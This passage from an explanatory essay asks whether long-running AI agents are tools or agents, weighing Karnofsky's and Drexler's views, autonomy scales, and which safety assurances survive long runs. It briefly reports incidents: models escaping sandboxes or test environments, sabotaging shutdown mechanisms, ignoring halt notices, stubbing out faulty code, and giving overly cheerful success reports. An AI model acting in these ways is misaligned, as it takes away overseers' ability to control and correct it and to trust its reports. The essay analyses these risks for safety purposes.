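| Who chooses the steps? | The authors of the compiler and the build file, in advance | The model, during the run | The model, during the run | The model, including when to run again |
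| Does it act or report? | It writes files to a build folder | It mostly reports, though its searches reach outside services | It edits a copy and proposes a change, or does more if it has live credentials | It depends on the permissions |
| How long does it work? | Ten hours in this example | Usually minutes | Minutes or hours | Perhaps minutes per pass, for days |
| Does an aim persist after the result? | No | No | Not normally | Yes, until the schedule ends |

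Running for hours without human review is not enough to make software an agent. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. If a developer has it build a huge program overnight, it may run for ten hours and take a vast number of steps that nobody approved, yet hardly anyone would call it an agent. Many teams have a timer start the build every night, and that doesn't make the compiler an agent either.

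The compiler differs from a coding agent mainly in who chose the steps. The people who wrote the compiler fixed its rules beforehand. A modern compiler does pick the faster of several possible sequences of instructions, but all of them should make the program behave in the same way. If the code contains an error that breaks the rules of the language, the compiler reports the error and doesn't produce a finished program. A coding agent might correct the error, remove the feature that contains it, or replace the faulty part with an empty stand-in, as the agents did for a while in the Bun port. The developer can predict how the compiler will handle the error, but has to look at the agent's work to find out what it did.

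A compiler's work can cause harm even though it is predictable. If the last line of the build file publishes the program to a live shop, a mistake in the code that calculates tax could overcharge every customer who orders overnight. An ordinary script can do as much damage as an agent with the same access.

The self-scheduling agent is the least tool-like of the four, although each pass may take only a minute. On each pass, it decides what to do and, in some products, how long to wait before the next one. A nightly timer also keeps running, but it repeats a fixed command.

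### The case for calling it tool use

Drexler's account supports the strongest case for calling a long run tool use. A person sets the task, the harness limits the resources, and the system returns control at the end and keeps no aim afterward. The short repair to auth.ts, the file with the failing tests, meets all four conditions, but each is harder to meet in a longer run.

A person does set the task, but often only in outline. The developer asks the model to correct the sales tax, and the model decides whether that includes past orders. When an orchestrator starts subagents, it writes their tasks. Defenders of the tool view can point out that clients give accountants equally vague instructions, but an accountant isn't a tool, so the comparison suggests that the user has delegated the work.

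A resource limit binds a run when the harness enforces it, as with Google's 60-minute cap on research runs. But a limit on time or money doesn't necessarily limit harm, because an agent with a $5 budget could still email 200 customers the wrong price. A bounded task in Drexler's sense therefore needs limits on what the run may change as well as on what it may spend. These limits also have to hold when the model works against them, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it eventually found a way out of its sandbox.

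The harness can guarantee that the loop ends and the user regains control, but that control may not cover what the agent has already sent or scheduled.

The claim that no aim remains is probably the soundest of the four for an ordinary run, if the agent has scheduled nothing and saved no instructions for later. But the aim also matters during the run. A system that translates one sentence finishes before anyone could interrupt it, whereas a run with four hours of work left is more likely to succeed if nobody stops it. Avoiding a stop could therefore help the system complete even a bounded task, especially when much of the task remains.

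Some of the earlier evidence fits this concern. Several models kept working after a notice to halt, and others sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. The assigned task is enough to explain these results, so they don't show that the models valued their own survival. Drexler would answer that developers can train systems to suppress wasteful behaviour outside the task. That may work, but if the training rewards only finished tasks, it could just as well teach a model to ignore interruptions.

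### The case against

Those who say a run of several hours is no longer tool use argue that the model chooses the means, pursues its goal past obstacles and changes the world before anyone checks its work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, focuses on the obstacles. It argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, and that a screwdriver that could plan its way out of the toolbox would no longer be just a tool. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out.

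The model chooses how to carry out the request, but this alone is little evidence that the run isn't tool use. Google Maps chooses a route, and a chess program finds moves its programmers never thought of. Both are tools under Karnofsky's definition as long as a person decides whether to use the answer.

Persistence is a matter of degree, and people often want it. A download program should reconnect after losing its connection, even ten times, and a coding agent that gave up at the first failed test would be useless. Whether persistence is appropriate depends on the kind of obstacle. A lost connection is a fault, whereas a refused permission usually reflects somebody's decision. An agent that tries to get round both in the same way is no longer following the person who set the limit. The supplement gives examples of this, but they are individual incidents and can't be used to estimate how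 often it happens in ordinary use.

*Tools want to become agents* suggests that even a system that only plans could end up acting as an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. The system is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. But a person still has to accept that plan, and Karnofsky would say that this requirement is the safeguard.

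Whether a run has real-world effects before anyone reviews its work depends mostly on its permissions. One harness may let a model open a pull request, while another lets the same model change the tax rates in the live shop. The first run acts as an agent inside the sandbox, but it only proposes a change to the shop, so in its effect on the shop it is close to Karnofsky's tool.

Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the proposal. The Bun pull request was too long to check line by line, so the person who merged it had to rely on tests and other models. Gwern makes a related point about navigation apps, which control no cars but can change traffic across a city because so many drivers follow their directions. Whether software reports or acts matters less when people accept nearly every suggestion it makes.

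The number of hours doesn't determine whether a run is tool use. By Karnofsky's definition, a deep research run is close to a tool, but an agent that changes the live tax rates without asking isn't one, even if it finishes in ten seconds. By Drexler's standard, both could qualify as bounded services with suitable limits. Much of the disagreement over the word "tool" comes from mixing these two standards.

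### Degrees of autonomy

Some researchers avoid the choice between tool and agent by measuring autonomy in degrees. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent when needed, while an observer watches the agent work independently and can do little except stop it. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is.

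That separation is helpful here because one coding agent can occupy several levels. If the agent asks about risky commands, the user is an approver. If an automated check replaces those prompts, the user moves towards being an observer, although the model and the task are the same. But a user's formal role may exaggerate what they do, since somebody who clicks "approve" without reading still counts as an approver on the scale.

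*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions rather than on a single scale: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. These help explain why the overnight compiler seems so different from a coding agent that runs for just as long. The compiler does one kind of job with a simple goal and can affect little beyond its build folder. Running time is not one of the dimensions, which seems right.

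Scales like these are more informative than a label, but a single rating for a whole run can mislead. An agent might make 1,990 calls that only read files and ten that charge customers' cards. A reader can learn little about those ten calls from the run's average level of autonomy, even though they may be the only ones that cause problems.

### Which assurances carry over

The word "tool" still matters when people infer from it that a system is safe. Safety assurances based on limits on access, spending and scheduled work still hold in a long run if the software enforces those limits, because they don't depend on anyone reading the output. The requirement for a human request also still applies, but it limits only how runs begin.

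Other assurances depend on a person seeing the result before it has consequences. Karnofsky could discard a bad route because he saw it before he started driving. A shop owner can likewise discard a draft email, but not one the agent has already sent. Comparing alternatives, asking for an explanation or trying again with different settings is also much less useful once the result has taken effect.

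Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to trick its user depends on how developers trained the system. Having a human read the output doesn't make the claim true. Drexler argues that developers can train a system to give good advice without training it to get the advice accepted, but he concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons. A cheerful report of success could be appealing for the wrong reasons whether the run lasted ten seconds or ten hours, and a user who reads only the report would have trouble noticing.

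A developer can recover some of the lost protection by holding irreversible tool calls in a queue until a person has checked them. For those calls, the system calculates and reports, and a person decides, as Karnofsky had in mind. The system can carry out the other calls by itself.
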